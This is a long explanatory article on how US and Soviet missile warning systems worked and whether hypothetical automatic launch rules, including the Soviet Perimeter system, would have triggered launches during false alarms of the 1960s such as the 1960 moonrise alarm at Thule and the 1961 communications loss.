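# Whether automatic nuclear launch systems would have started a war during Cold War false alarms

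## How did missile warning and launch decisions work during the Cold War?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use at short notice, and each built a network of satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack by the other. Several times these networks reported an attack when none was under way. Such a report is a false alarm, whether a sensor, a computer, a communication fault or a human error caused it. No false alarm led to a launch, and people made the decision each time. An automatic launch system would instead have issued a nuclear launch order without a human decision once set conditions were met. Judging how it would have responded to the false alarms requires knowing how a warning travelled, who saw it, and what else had to happen before a missile could launch.

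### Flight times and the pressure to decide early

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needed about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) could arrive much sooner, because the submarine could fire from near the coast. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, compared ways to protect a new American missile, the MX. OTA's *MX Missile Basing* gives SLBM flight times of 8 to 15 minutes to the central United States and 5 to 10 minutes to a coastal target such as Washington.

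These times mattered because most ICBMs stood in fixed underground silos, where an incoming warhead might destroy them unless they had already been launched. OTA estimated that crews could still launch the missiles if the order reached them a few minutes before impact, which on paper gave a President more than twenty minutes to decide. Soviet SLBMs could remove much of that time. OTA assumed that they were too few and too inaccurate to be the main threat to American silos, but they could destroy command bunkers and communication centres early in the attack. The people with authority to launch might therefore have perhaps ten minutes to act, even if the silos were not hit for half an hour.

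Estimates of the usable time were shorter still. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute, quotes a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates. According to Gates, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, understood that the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Carrying out the order took more time. A 1975 RAND Corporation study, included in another of the archive's collections (2019), put the interval between a President's decision and the missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas had allowed fifteen minutes for transmitting and executing the order. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman ICBM launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of rapid launch, thought the fifteen-minute figure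 was out of date and said that crews needed three minutes at most.

In mid-1981 Pentagon officials tested the whole process on paper. One scenario left 3.5 minutes between the first submarine-launched ballistic missile leaving the water and the attacks on American command systems. The officials found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. This shortage of time makes an automatic system attractive, because a computer could take over the slowest part of the sequence.

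### When to retaliate

Governments could plan to respond to a nuclear attack at different times. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Ride-out means absorbing the attack first and then retaliating with the surviving weapons. Launch under attack means launching while the attack is in progress, but the Americans and Soviets used the term differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning. Blair described a somewhat stricter American practice, in which commanders with advance instructions had to wait for confirmation of an attack. In Soviet planning, launch under attack meant launching after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while more warheads were still on their way.

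A faulty computer can report missiles that do not exist, but it cannot make warheads explode. A force that launches on warning is therefore exposed to every error in its warning network, while one that waits for explosions is exposed to far fewer, chiefly a false report of a detonation or an accidental detonation.

American policy moved gradually towards early launch. The first planners to consider it immediately saw the main objection, that an ICBM, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled. In an early study, the planning board of the National Security Council judged it essential to avoid launching such missiles on a false warning. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office. But Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a launch officer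 between 1972 and 1974. On 1 October 1979 the United States added a launch-under-attack option for Minuteman missiles to its nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, and during the 1980s planners extended the option to bombers and submarine missiles.

Officials in the Carter administration disagreed about the option of launching missiles on warning of an attack. A 1978 Pentagon study found that the option might strengthen deterrence, because Soviet leaders could not count on destroying American missiles in their silos. It also concluded that a President could decide within a few minutes, but that policy should not require him to. In 1979 William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, advised cancelling the option because the warning system was not good enough to show that American ICBMs were under attack. His advice had no effect. Under President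 Reagan, National Security Decision Directive 13 stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners unsure how it would respond.

The dispute was about how much time and evidence a President should have before deciding whether to launch. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, the national leadership still made that decision, and the American procedure for handling warnings led up to it step by step.

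### How a warning reached American leaders

The clearest public description of the procedure comes from a Senate investigation of false alarms. In June 1980, faulty equipment at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that assessed missile warnings, twice produced false reports of a Soviet attack. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how a warning passed from the sensors to the President.

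The first sign of an attack would come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. The system compared each heat source with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. OTA estimated that such satellites could count the launches and identify the types of missile almost immediately, but would need several more minutes to give even a rough idea of the targets. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a launch. Engineers had to make the detectors sensitive enough to avoid missing a missile without flooding the operators with irrelevant signals.

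That trade-off continued after the Cold War. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which divides warning into detecting an event against background noise, deciding whether it is threatening, and notifying the command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports at each stage but can never reduce it to zero.

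Ground-based radars would report next. A radar tracks the missile itself as a solid object. This relies on a different physical effect from the satellite's, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. This cross-check is called dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater called it a fundamental and critical feature of the design, and Hayes finds that the 2011 instruction still includes it. The McDonnell Douglas analysts said there was only an infinitesimal chance that two such different systems would give matching false alarms at the same moment. Even if they were right, the cross-check protects only against false readings by the sensors, not against faults in the equipment that processes their data or passes on the results.

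The data went to four command posts. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater describe routes that did not connect every sensor to all four posts.

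| Sensor | What it would detect | Where its data went |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | ICBM and SLBM launches, shortly after launch | Directly to all four command posts |
| Pave Paws radars | SLBMs from off the east and west coasts, within minutes of launch | Directly to all four command posts |
| Two older radars in Florida | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | To NORAD only |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars | ICBMs, several minutes after the first SLBM detections | To NORAD only |
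| Perimeter Acquisition Radar | ICBMs in the last phase of flight | To NORAD only |

NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three command posts. For an SLBM attack, a duty officer at SAC had two separate displays, one fed directly by the satellites and Pave Paws and one fed by NORAD. SAC and the Pentagon received data from the BMEWS radars, the first radars to detect ICBMs in flight, only through NORAD, although satellite data on the same launches reached them directly. NORAD also constantly sent filler messages over the same circuits so that the other command posts could check that the lines were open. Until the summer of 1980, a filler message had the same format as a real attack message, but with zeros for the number of missiles.

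This arrangement let officers compare the two displays. If the NORAD display showed missiles and the direct display showed none, they had good reason to suspect NORAD's equipment. A machine that read only the NORAD messages could not have detected the discrepancy.

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts began a conference call, which could rise through three levels.

The Missile Display Conference linked the duty officers at the command posts so they could evaluate the data. It ended when the NORAD commander judged whether a threat to North America existed, and it did not order attacks. SAC could meanwhile protect its own aircraft. Until the June 1980 alarms, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, and the crews then went to their aircraft and started the engines. This response was nearly automatic,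 but SAC could reverse it by telling the crews to shut the engines down. After the alarms, SAC told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should first compare the data SAC received directly with NORAD's.

If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. While they were still deciding what the warning meant, they could order preliminary measures to help the forces survive, such as readying an airborne command post for take-off.

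The Missile Attack Conference brought in all the senior leaders, including the President. They would consider whether to retaliate only at this level, and nobody had convened one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater issued their report.

The two senators concluded that trained people judged the data at every step and that only those people could direct action. They also recommended keeping the officers who determined whether the country was under attack separate from those who managed the response. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown similarly told President Carter in June 1980 that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable step. An automatic launch system would have removed both this separation and the safeguards, because the finding that an attack was under way would itself have set off the response.

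The procedure worked well at slowing the response to a false alarm, but a real attack might not have left time for it. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which reviewed the Pentagon in 1970, doubted that any President could be sure an attack was in progress unless he already had confirmation of nuclear explosions. Soviet planners built their procedure around confirming such explosions.

### How a warning reached Soviet leaders

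Evidence on the Soviet side is more limited. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws largely on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, because almost no documents on accidents are available. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, marks several details as uncertain, including exactly who is on the final conference call.

A Soviet warning began at a divisional command centre. One division operated the early-warning satellites from Serpukhov-15 in the Kaluga region, and other divisions operated the radars. Computers processed the data and graded the alarm, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The divisional centre passed the warning to the command post of the early-warning army, which added its own assessment and sent both to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces. That centre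 passed the warning to the command centre of the General Staff, the first body in the chain with authority to act on it. Some alarms apparently went up the whole chain automatically, and the lower centres' assessments followed.

If the General Staff's duty officer considered the alarm valid, he contacted the leadership over a secure network called Kavkaz. The conference call probably had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the Minister of Defence and the Chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. If the participants agreed, they used portable terminals called Cheget to send the preliminary command.

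In peacetime the Soviet system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The preliminary command removed that block by making it possible to transmit one, but did not itself launch any missiles. Podvig infers that the leaders might have sent it on fairly modest evidence, because they would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to act through the backup system Perimeter if the leadership was destroyed.

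The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Once that confirmation came, the leadership could decide whether to issue the launch order. A Soviet official whom Podvig interviewed suggested that the leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single explosion, since they could have taken it for an accident.

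Geography partly explains why the Soviet Union was prepared to wait. It had no radars near American territory, so its radars detected incoming missiles too late for a considered launch on warning. Satellites could confirm an attack independently but, in Podvig's analysis, did not lengthen the time for a decision. The Soviet Union also had less need to launch early, because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy its force in the silos, and its planners needed only part of that force to retaliate. By one Soviet estimate, about 15 per cent of the mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government commission had recommended riding out an attack after a dispute between missile designers in the late 1960s. In the early 1980s the military began moving to launch under attack, in which the launch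 order would still come only after the first explosions. It hardened its silos and missiles so that ICBMs could be fired even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved, though the National Security Archive cautions that no definitive information exists on its role. An American intelligence report from the Carter years estimated that up to 70 per cent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Podvig agrees that the equipment allowed a launch on warning alone, but maintains that Soviet leaders would have found it extremely risky. His account explains more of the system's design, because a preliminary command that unlocks the system without firing anything would have little purpose if the leaders intended to launch as soon as the alarm arrived.

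### The counterfactual question

As these sources describe them, neither procedure allowed a warning to become a launch order by itself in ordinary peacetime operation. However, OTA noted that a government could decide in advance how to answer a given type of attack and have the answer "wired into" its ICBM system. OTA offered this as an extreme example of a possible procedure and did not recommend it. It also warned that any system for launching under attack might fail to fire during a real attack or might fire when there was none, which is the failure relevant to false alarms.

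Testing an automatic launch system against a past false alarm requires keeping the alarm as it was, with the same fault, the same data reaching the same command posts, and the same number of minutes before it clears. Adding better sensors or stricter checks to the warning system would change the alarm, so any stricter checks should be part of the automatic system's launch condition. That condition might be a processed message from a command centre, a report from one type of sensor, matching reports from two types, a loss of contact, or nuclear explosions combined with the loss of the leadership. The same alarm could meet one of these conditions but not the others.

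The machine must also take over the launch decision. A device that only started SAC's bomber engines or sent the Soviet preliminary command would have raised the alert level without launching anything. The question for each false alarm is whether a machine would have issued a launch order if it had replaced the people who made the decision and received the same information. The alarms are documented, but the machine's response has to be inferred from its rule. Whether the missiles would have flown after a launch order, and what the other side would have done next, are separate questions.

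## Which automatic launch systems were built or proposed, and what would have set them off?

The best evidence indicates that neither superpower put a fully automatic launch system into service. Soviet engineers designed one, but the Chief of the General Staff apparently rejected it in the mid-1980s. In the United States, a computer manager sued the Secretary of Defense in the same decade to stop the country from launching missiles as soon as computers indicated that it was under attack. The Soviet system would have launched only after nuclear explosions, while the American one would have acted on reports of missiles still in flight. Judging whether a false alarm would have set off a launch therefore requires stating each possible trigger exactly.

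### Five launch rules

Under each rule in the table, the machine issues a launch order without human approval if the condition in the second column is true.

| Rule | The machine launches if | A false input that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Message rule | A command centre's processed data report an attack | A computer fault or a training exercise that produces an attack message |
| Single-sensor rule | One type of sensor, such as a satellite or a radar, reports an attack | Sunlight on clouds (satellite) or a research rocket (radar) |
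| Two-sensor rule | Two types of sensor relying on different physical signals both report an attack | A real missile on a harmless flight, or two separate errors at the same moment |
| Loss-of-contact rule | Communication with warning sites or command posts fails | A broken cable or a network failure |
| Detonation rule | Detectors register nuclear explosions on home territory and contact with the leadership fails | A terrorist bomb, an accidental detonation or a large meteor, combined with a communications failure |

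A machine following the message rule relies on whatever the processing computers send it. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's RAND paper on inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, gives two examples of errors that arose in the computers rather than the sensors. In 1979 a training tape ran by mistake on NORAD's computers, and in 1980 a faulty chip there falsely indicated incoming missiles. Sensor errors could also trigger a machine following this rule, because the computers may process a false reading correctly and pass it on.

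The single-sensor rule bypasses the processing computers but relies on one kind of measurement, so the result of each replay depends on which sensor the machine reads. Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for an ICBM launch in 1983, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket apparently looked like an SLBM to Russian radar. Barrett says satellites might also misread fires at oil or gas facilities. A machine that read only radars would not have made the 1983 error, because sunlight cannot produce a radar track.

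The two-sensor rule makes the dual-phenomenology check a condition for launch. It rules out false alarms caused by sunlight and most other natural sources, but not those caused by real missiles that are not part of an attack. Such a missile has a hot plume and a solid body, so both sensors would correctly detect it. Barrett's examples include missiles launched by other countries and American ICBMs refitted with conventional warheads.

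The rule's safety also depends on how the data reach the machine. If both reports pass through the same computer, one fault there can produce false versions of both, making the rule no safer than the message rule. At SAC, a fault at NORAD could have produced a false report of an ICBM attack from the BMEWS radars but not from the satellites, whose report came directly to SAC.

Waiting for the second sensor delays a launch. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. He said that Soviet satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that his service did not consider it confirmed until radar had established the missiles' trajectory, about 14 minutes before the first impact. On these figures, a Soviet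 machine that required both sensors would have launched some 16 minutes later than one that relied on satellites alone.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, the Soviet "missile attack" signal normally required radar to confirm what the satellites had seen. But the satellites did not cover every possible launch site. For missiles launched from other sites, the warning network could send the signal on radar data alone, probably after tracking the targets for longer and applying stricter criteria. A machine connected to this signal would have followed the two-sensor rule for some attacks and the single-sensor rule for others.

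Under the loss-of-contact rule, silence counts as evidence of an attack. This is somewhat reasonable, because an attacker would probably strike command posts and communications early. However, ordinary faults also cause silence, and this is the only one of the five rules that can trigger a launch without any report of a missile or an explosion. In one of Barrett's scenarios, a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, but orbital debris destroys the satellite before operators can use it to identify the flares. The operators have to consider whether the loss was sabotage, while a system following this rule would count it as an attack.

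The detonation rule is the hardest to satisfy because it requires two conditions, one of which is physical destruction. It is also the closest to Soviet practice, in which the launch order had to wait for explosions. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig's website, reproduces handwritten notes that describe this requirement. They were written by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. The Soviet leadership would still have had to give the order, but the rule in the table removes that step.

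### Requiring a minimum number of missiles

Designers could add a minimum attack size to the three rules that use warning data, so that the machine would launch only if the report showed at least N missiles, with N fixed in advance. The reasoning is that nobody would begin a nuclear war with one or two missiles, so a report of so few is probably due to an error or an accident. Soviet computers already graded alarms by size and could have supplied the information for this test.

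This condition would prevent a launch if an error produced a few false missiles, but not if it imitated a full-scale attack, as the 1979 training tape did. If N were high, the machine would also fail to respond to a few submarine missiles aimed at command centres, which is how a real attack might begin.

The Soviet network seems to have used a size threshold for almost the opposite purpose. According to the 2001 chapter, a satellite warning probably needed confirmation at the command posts of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If the number of attack indications exceeded a certain minimum, however, the signal might have gone automatically to the highest levels without confirmation. This would have saved time in a large attack, when time mattered most, but a large false alarm would also have met fewer checks than a small one on its way to the leadership.

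The loss-of-contact rule does not depend on a count of missiles. The equivalent for the detonation rule would be a minimum number of explosions. Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident, so a machine set to launch after one explosion could have retaliated when they would not have.

### How Perimeter worked

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation, a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to a 2009 Daily Kos interview with a writer whose book covers the Dead Hand, this fear arose when the Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles and NATO was preparing to base Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official who joined Korobushin's interview, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles and concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

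Perimeter was meant to ensure that a launch order would still get through. Its central component was a group of command missiles, rockets that carried radio equipment and broadcast launch orders in flight. Korobushin said that these rockets stood in specially hardened silos, designed to withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary Soviet silos could. The 2001 chapter and Podvig's later account, which draws on Valery Yarynich's book *C3* (2003), give the following sequence for a retaliatory launch after the leadership's destruction:

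1. The leadership sends the preliminary command, giving a reserve command post conditional authority to retaliate.
2. The reserve post establishes that it has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
3. Detectors that record seismic waves and other effects of nuclear explosions register explosions on Soviet territory.
4. If all these conditions hold, the reserve post can issue a launch order with its own authorising codes.
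5. The command missiles take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

The first step was a human decision, and the reserve post had no authority without it. An explosion and a communications failure on an ordinary day would therefore not have been enough to cause a launch. Podvig reports that the designers of the command system also set a numerical safety goal, which was to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This was a design criterion, not a measured result, and it did not cover a launch by a reserve post that had received authority and then misread the situation.

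### Could Perimeter launch without people?

Sources disagree about the fourth step. Popular accounts often describe the whole system as a machine. Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* described a network of sensors and bunkers with a central computer, which became operational twenty years after *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which a Soviet device automatically destroys life on Earth after a nuclear attack. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) made the same comparison in reporting research by the journalist Nicholas Thompson. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, concluded from Thompson's own article that if the command structure was gone, the system passed authority to one man in a bunker with a launch button. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), which discussed present-day proposals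 for automated retaliation such as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, called Perimeter semiautomated.

Some of the confusion comes from the fifth step. Blair wrote that the command missiles could launch nearly the whole Russian missile force without human intervention. In a discussion under Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig agreed that individual missiles could be launched without their local crews. He argued that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate, since a person in the reserve post could decide and the missiles could still launch by remote control.

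Former Soviet officials also contradict one another about how the decision to launch would be made. Korobushin told his interviewer that a system called the Dead Hand was in place and would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. A combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off by accident, Korobushin replied that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. He did not say that the sensors could distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear attack.

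Nine months later, in September 1993, Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a leading Soviet missile research institute, gave a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, which used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command missiles if the leadership was dead or unable to communicate. The institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it, evidently after he became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said that Akhromeev acted on advice from Korobushin, the officer who had described the system as working. As Hines and colleagues recorded Surikov's account, the trigger "was never realized".

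A third officer, Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, supported Surikov. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, quote him as saying the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. They also report that several interviewees believed the trigger had been deployed for use in a crisis. They name Blair and Steven Zaloga, a historian of the Soviet missile forces, as Western writers who hold that the automatic trigger became operational. Barrett reads an earlier book by Blair (1995) as saying the Dead Hand procedures had been only partly deployed.

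These interviews took place years after the events, and the accounts by Korobushin and Surikov survive as summaries written from notes. A document from the period is stronger evidence. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's Military Industry Department, complained that an important proposal had not received adequate attention. The proposal was for a fully automated retaliatory system that the top leadership would activate in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The notification would presumably have discouraged the Americans from attempting a decapitating strike, which a secret system could not do. As a senior official responsible for the arms industry, Belyakov is unlikely to have complained that the proposal was neglected if the system had already been in service.

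The 2001 chapter describes another automatic design, which planners rejected because they recognised that it might be impossible to stop the process once it had begun. The supreme commander could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If its command station then received no order to stop within a set period, it would have launched the command missiles automatically. The delay would have allowed the leaders to cancel after a false warning, while still guaranteeing retaliation if they were dead. The chapter does not mention a detected explosion as part of this trigger, so if the commander had activated the system during a false alarm and the communication line had then failed, that could have been enough to cause a launch.

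The evidence favours Podvig's conclusion that Soviet leaders discussed the automatic mode but never operated the system in it. Korobushin's account may combine the command missiles, which existed, with the trigger that Surikov designed, which probably did not enter service, though this is an inference. Podvig acknowledges that outsiders do not know how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post had. An officer instructed to launch once three conditions were met might have behaved much like a machine, but he could still have hesitated or asked what else might explain the conditions.

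Even if the system was to stay off until a crisis, as Korobushin said, that would have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kataev said his department regarded the early 1980s as a crisis and "a pre-wartime period", and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Officials who saw the situation that way might have left an automatic system on for years.

### How a detonation system could be wrong

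Barrett describes a scenario in which a single bomb could mislead a system like Perimeter during a confrontation between post-Soviet Russia and NATO. Russian leaders activate the Dead Hand procedures and give an official in a bunker near Moscow authority to launch if he loses contact with headquarters and the detectors register nuclear explosions nearby. Heavy traffic and apparent cyberattacks are already disrupting the communication lines. Terrorists then explode a nuclear weapon near Washington, and another explodes in the Moscow region two minutes later. The Moscow blast sets off the detectors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, but the bunker keeps some of its links to the missiles.

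The official feels the explosion and sees on his console that all the conditions for retaliation have been met. He does not know about the bomb near Washington, which would suggest that the United States had not carried out the attack. He has an hour to decide and no way to learn more.

One explosion near the command centre can meet both conditions, because it can also cut off contact. The loss of contact then adds little evidence about who attacked or whether a wider attack is under way. Requiring both conditions would give strong protection if their false causes were independent, because two unlikely events would have to coincide.

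Barrett also considers meteors, which can produce light and pressure waves like those of a nuclear explosion. About eight a year explode with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, and about one a year reaches 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1990 American satellites detected a meteor explosion over the central Pacific that looked like a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it. In Barrett's model, a meteor could mislead the Russian system only if it exploded near Moscow, resembled a nuclear attack and coincided with a loss of communications. For a launch to follow, leaders must also have activated the system and the operator must let the launch go ahead. Full automation would remove only the operator's decision, which is the one condition that depends on someone judging the evidence at the time.

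Barrett also attributes to Blair the argument that a Dead Hand reduces the danger, because leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Soviet generals may therefore have been the system's most important audience, which would help explain why Moscow kept it secret. The argument applies to a semiautomatic Perimeter as well as a fully automatic one, because it depends on the system waiting for explosions, which either version can do.

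### The American lawsuit over launch on warning

The American argument about automation was mainly about speed. If people cannot assess a warning, obtain a decision and transmit it in the time available, launch on warning can work only if the computers' finding triggers the launch directly. The Pentagon's 1981 paper exercise supports this for the shortest warning times, but an attack by ICBMs alone would have given a President much more time. A President who ran out of time could also ride out the attack. Launch on warning would therefore have to be automatic only if the government insisted on launching before impact even when warning time was shortest.

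Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, to prevent the United States from launching as soon as computers determined that an attack was under way. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported the suit. Johnson argued that such a policy violated Congress's power to declare war. At the appeal hearing on 10 July 1985, his lawyer asked for a declaration that the launch-on-warning capability was unconstitutional (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, *Johnson v. Weinberger*, 1985).

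The district court dismissed Johnson's case in July 1984 because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the appeals court had a different reason, a lack of evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning as a policy.

Neither reason settled whether launch on warning would be automatic in practice. The appeals court's reason also did not address the difference between having an option and adopting a policy. The nuclear war plan already contained a launch-under-attack option, but it did not commit the President to launch before impact. Johnson was worried about what the system could do under pressure, and a court could not determine that from the absence of an official policy.

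The machine that Johnson feared would have followed the message rule, since it would have acted on the computers' own finding.

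## Would an automatic system have launched on the American false alarms of the 1960s?

A system that acted on radar reports would probably have launched in 1960 and 1962. One that treated silence as an attack would have launched in 1961 and might have done so in 1965 and 1967. One that required nuclear explosions would not have launched, although faulty detectors wrongly reported two in 1965. No system could have followed the two-sensor rule, because the United States had no second type of sensor in service for most of the decade.

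| False alarm | Message rule | Single-sensor rule (radar) | Loss-of-contact rule | Detonation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 5 October 1960 | Launch on the alarm level; no launch if the machine needed a predicted impact | Probable launch | No launch | No launch |
| Loss of contact, 24 November 1961 | No launch | No launch | Launch, unless the machine waited more than about four minutes | No launch |
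| "Missile" from Cuba, 28 October 1962 | Uncertain, because the report came by telephone | Probable launch | No launch | No launch |
| Blackout, November 1965 | No launch | No launch | Possible launch | No launch, but false explosions met one of the two conditions |
| Solar storm, 23 May 1967 | Probably no launch | Probably no launch | Launch if a jammed radar counted as lost | No launch |

### The moon over Greenland

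On 5 October 1960 the rising moon set off a missile alarm at Thule in Greenland, the first BMEWS radar site, which had begun initial operation four days earlier. The most reliable account is Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the Air Defense Command. The moon entered the lower of Thule's two fan-shaped search beams, 3.5 degrees above the horizon, and reached the upper one, at 7 degrees, 20 minutes later. NORAD's display went to alarm level five, then the highest. For a real missile, the computers should also have predicted where it would land. They made no prediction, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers later stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer.

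Other accounts disagree about how large the attack appeared to be. A 1962 newspaper report mentioned a single ICBM. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports dozens of missiles and adds that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack hard to believe. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes a massive attack reported with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray's version explains why the staff dismissed the alarm, and *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) agrees that they did so quickly, although an official history might play down an embarrassing episode. The number of missiles matters because a machine that required a minimum attack size before launching would have ignored one missile but not dozens.

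Under the message rule, a machine would have launched if it read NORAD's alarm level, but not if it waited for NORAD's data to include a predicted impact. Under the single-sensor rule, a machine reading Thule's detections directly would probably have launched.

The two-sensor rule could not have been used in 1960. Thule was the only BMEWS site in operation, and it did not yet have the tracking radar that was meant to reduce false alarms. Even with that radar, it would have had only one type of sensor. Infrared satellites were still being prepared for deployment at the end of the decade. A machine that required both radar and infrared detection would not have launched in response to the moon or to a real attack. A government that wanted automatic launch would have had to accept a weaker rule.

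The moon alarm alone might be an unfair test of an automatic system, because it came in the Thule radar's first week and the radar was not rated for automatic operation until 30 January 1961. False alarms continued after the moon problem was fixed, however. Passing vehicles and maintenance equipment caused electrical interference, which appeared in only one beam. Satellites and orbiting debris then set off alarms in both beams, at Thule and at a second site in Clear, Alaska, until engineers modified the equipment in July 1961. Requiring both beams to detect an object would have screened out the interference but not the satellites and debris.

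### Silence in 1961 and 1967

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, a signal board at SAC headquarters in Omaha showed a problem with the BMEWS radars. The officers on duty tried to call Air Defense Command headquarters in Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead. The Berlin crisis was at its height, and the silence could have meant an attack. According to Fryklund (1962) in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star report published about four months later, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the alert bombers to their runways. Contact returned after just over four minutes, but Power let the bombers keep moving. Within 12.5 minutes of his order, half of SAC's bomber force was ready to take off.

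The accounts agree that a single fault cut lines that should have been independent, but they disagree about what it was. Philips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, which relies mainly on the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a failed AT&T switch, and Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, blames a technician's error. Both Philips and the Union of Concerned Scientists say that a B-52 flying near Thule contacted the radar station and confirmed that there had been no attack. Fryklund does not mention the aircraft. Philips also lists the English radar at Fylingdales among the sites cut off, which must be wrong, because it did not begin operating until 1963.

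Unlike the better-known false alarms, this incident tests the loss-of-contact rule. No sensor reported a missile or an explosion, so only a machine following this rule could have launched. It would have done so unless its designers had built in a delay of more than about four minutes. A five-minute delay would have prevented the launch and still left ten minutes to respond to a real attack, since BMEWS was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning. Power could still reach his own bases by telephone, so a machine that required SAC to lose those connections as well would not have launched.

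Ray reports that fishing trawlers also cut the submarine cables serving BMEWS. Until September 1961, Thule had only one of its two planned main routes to Colorado.

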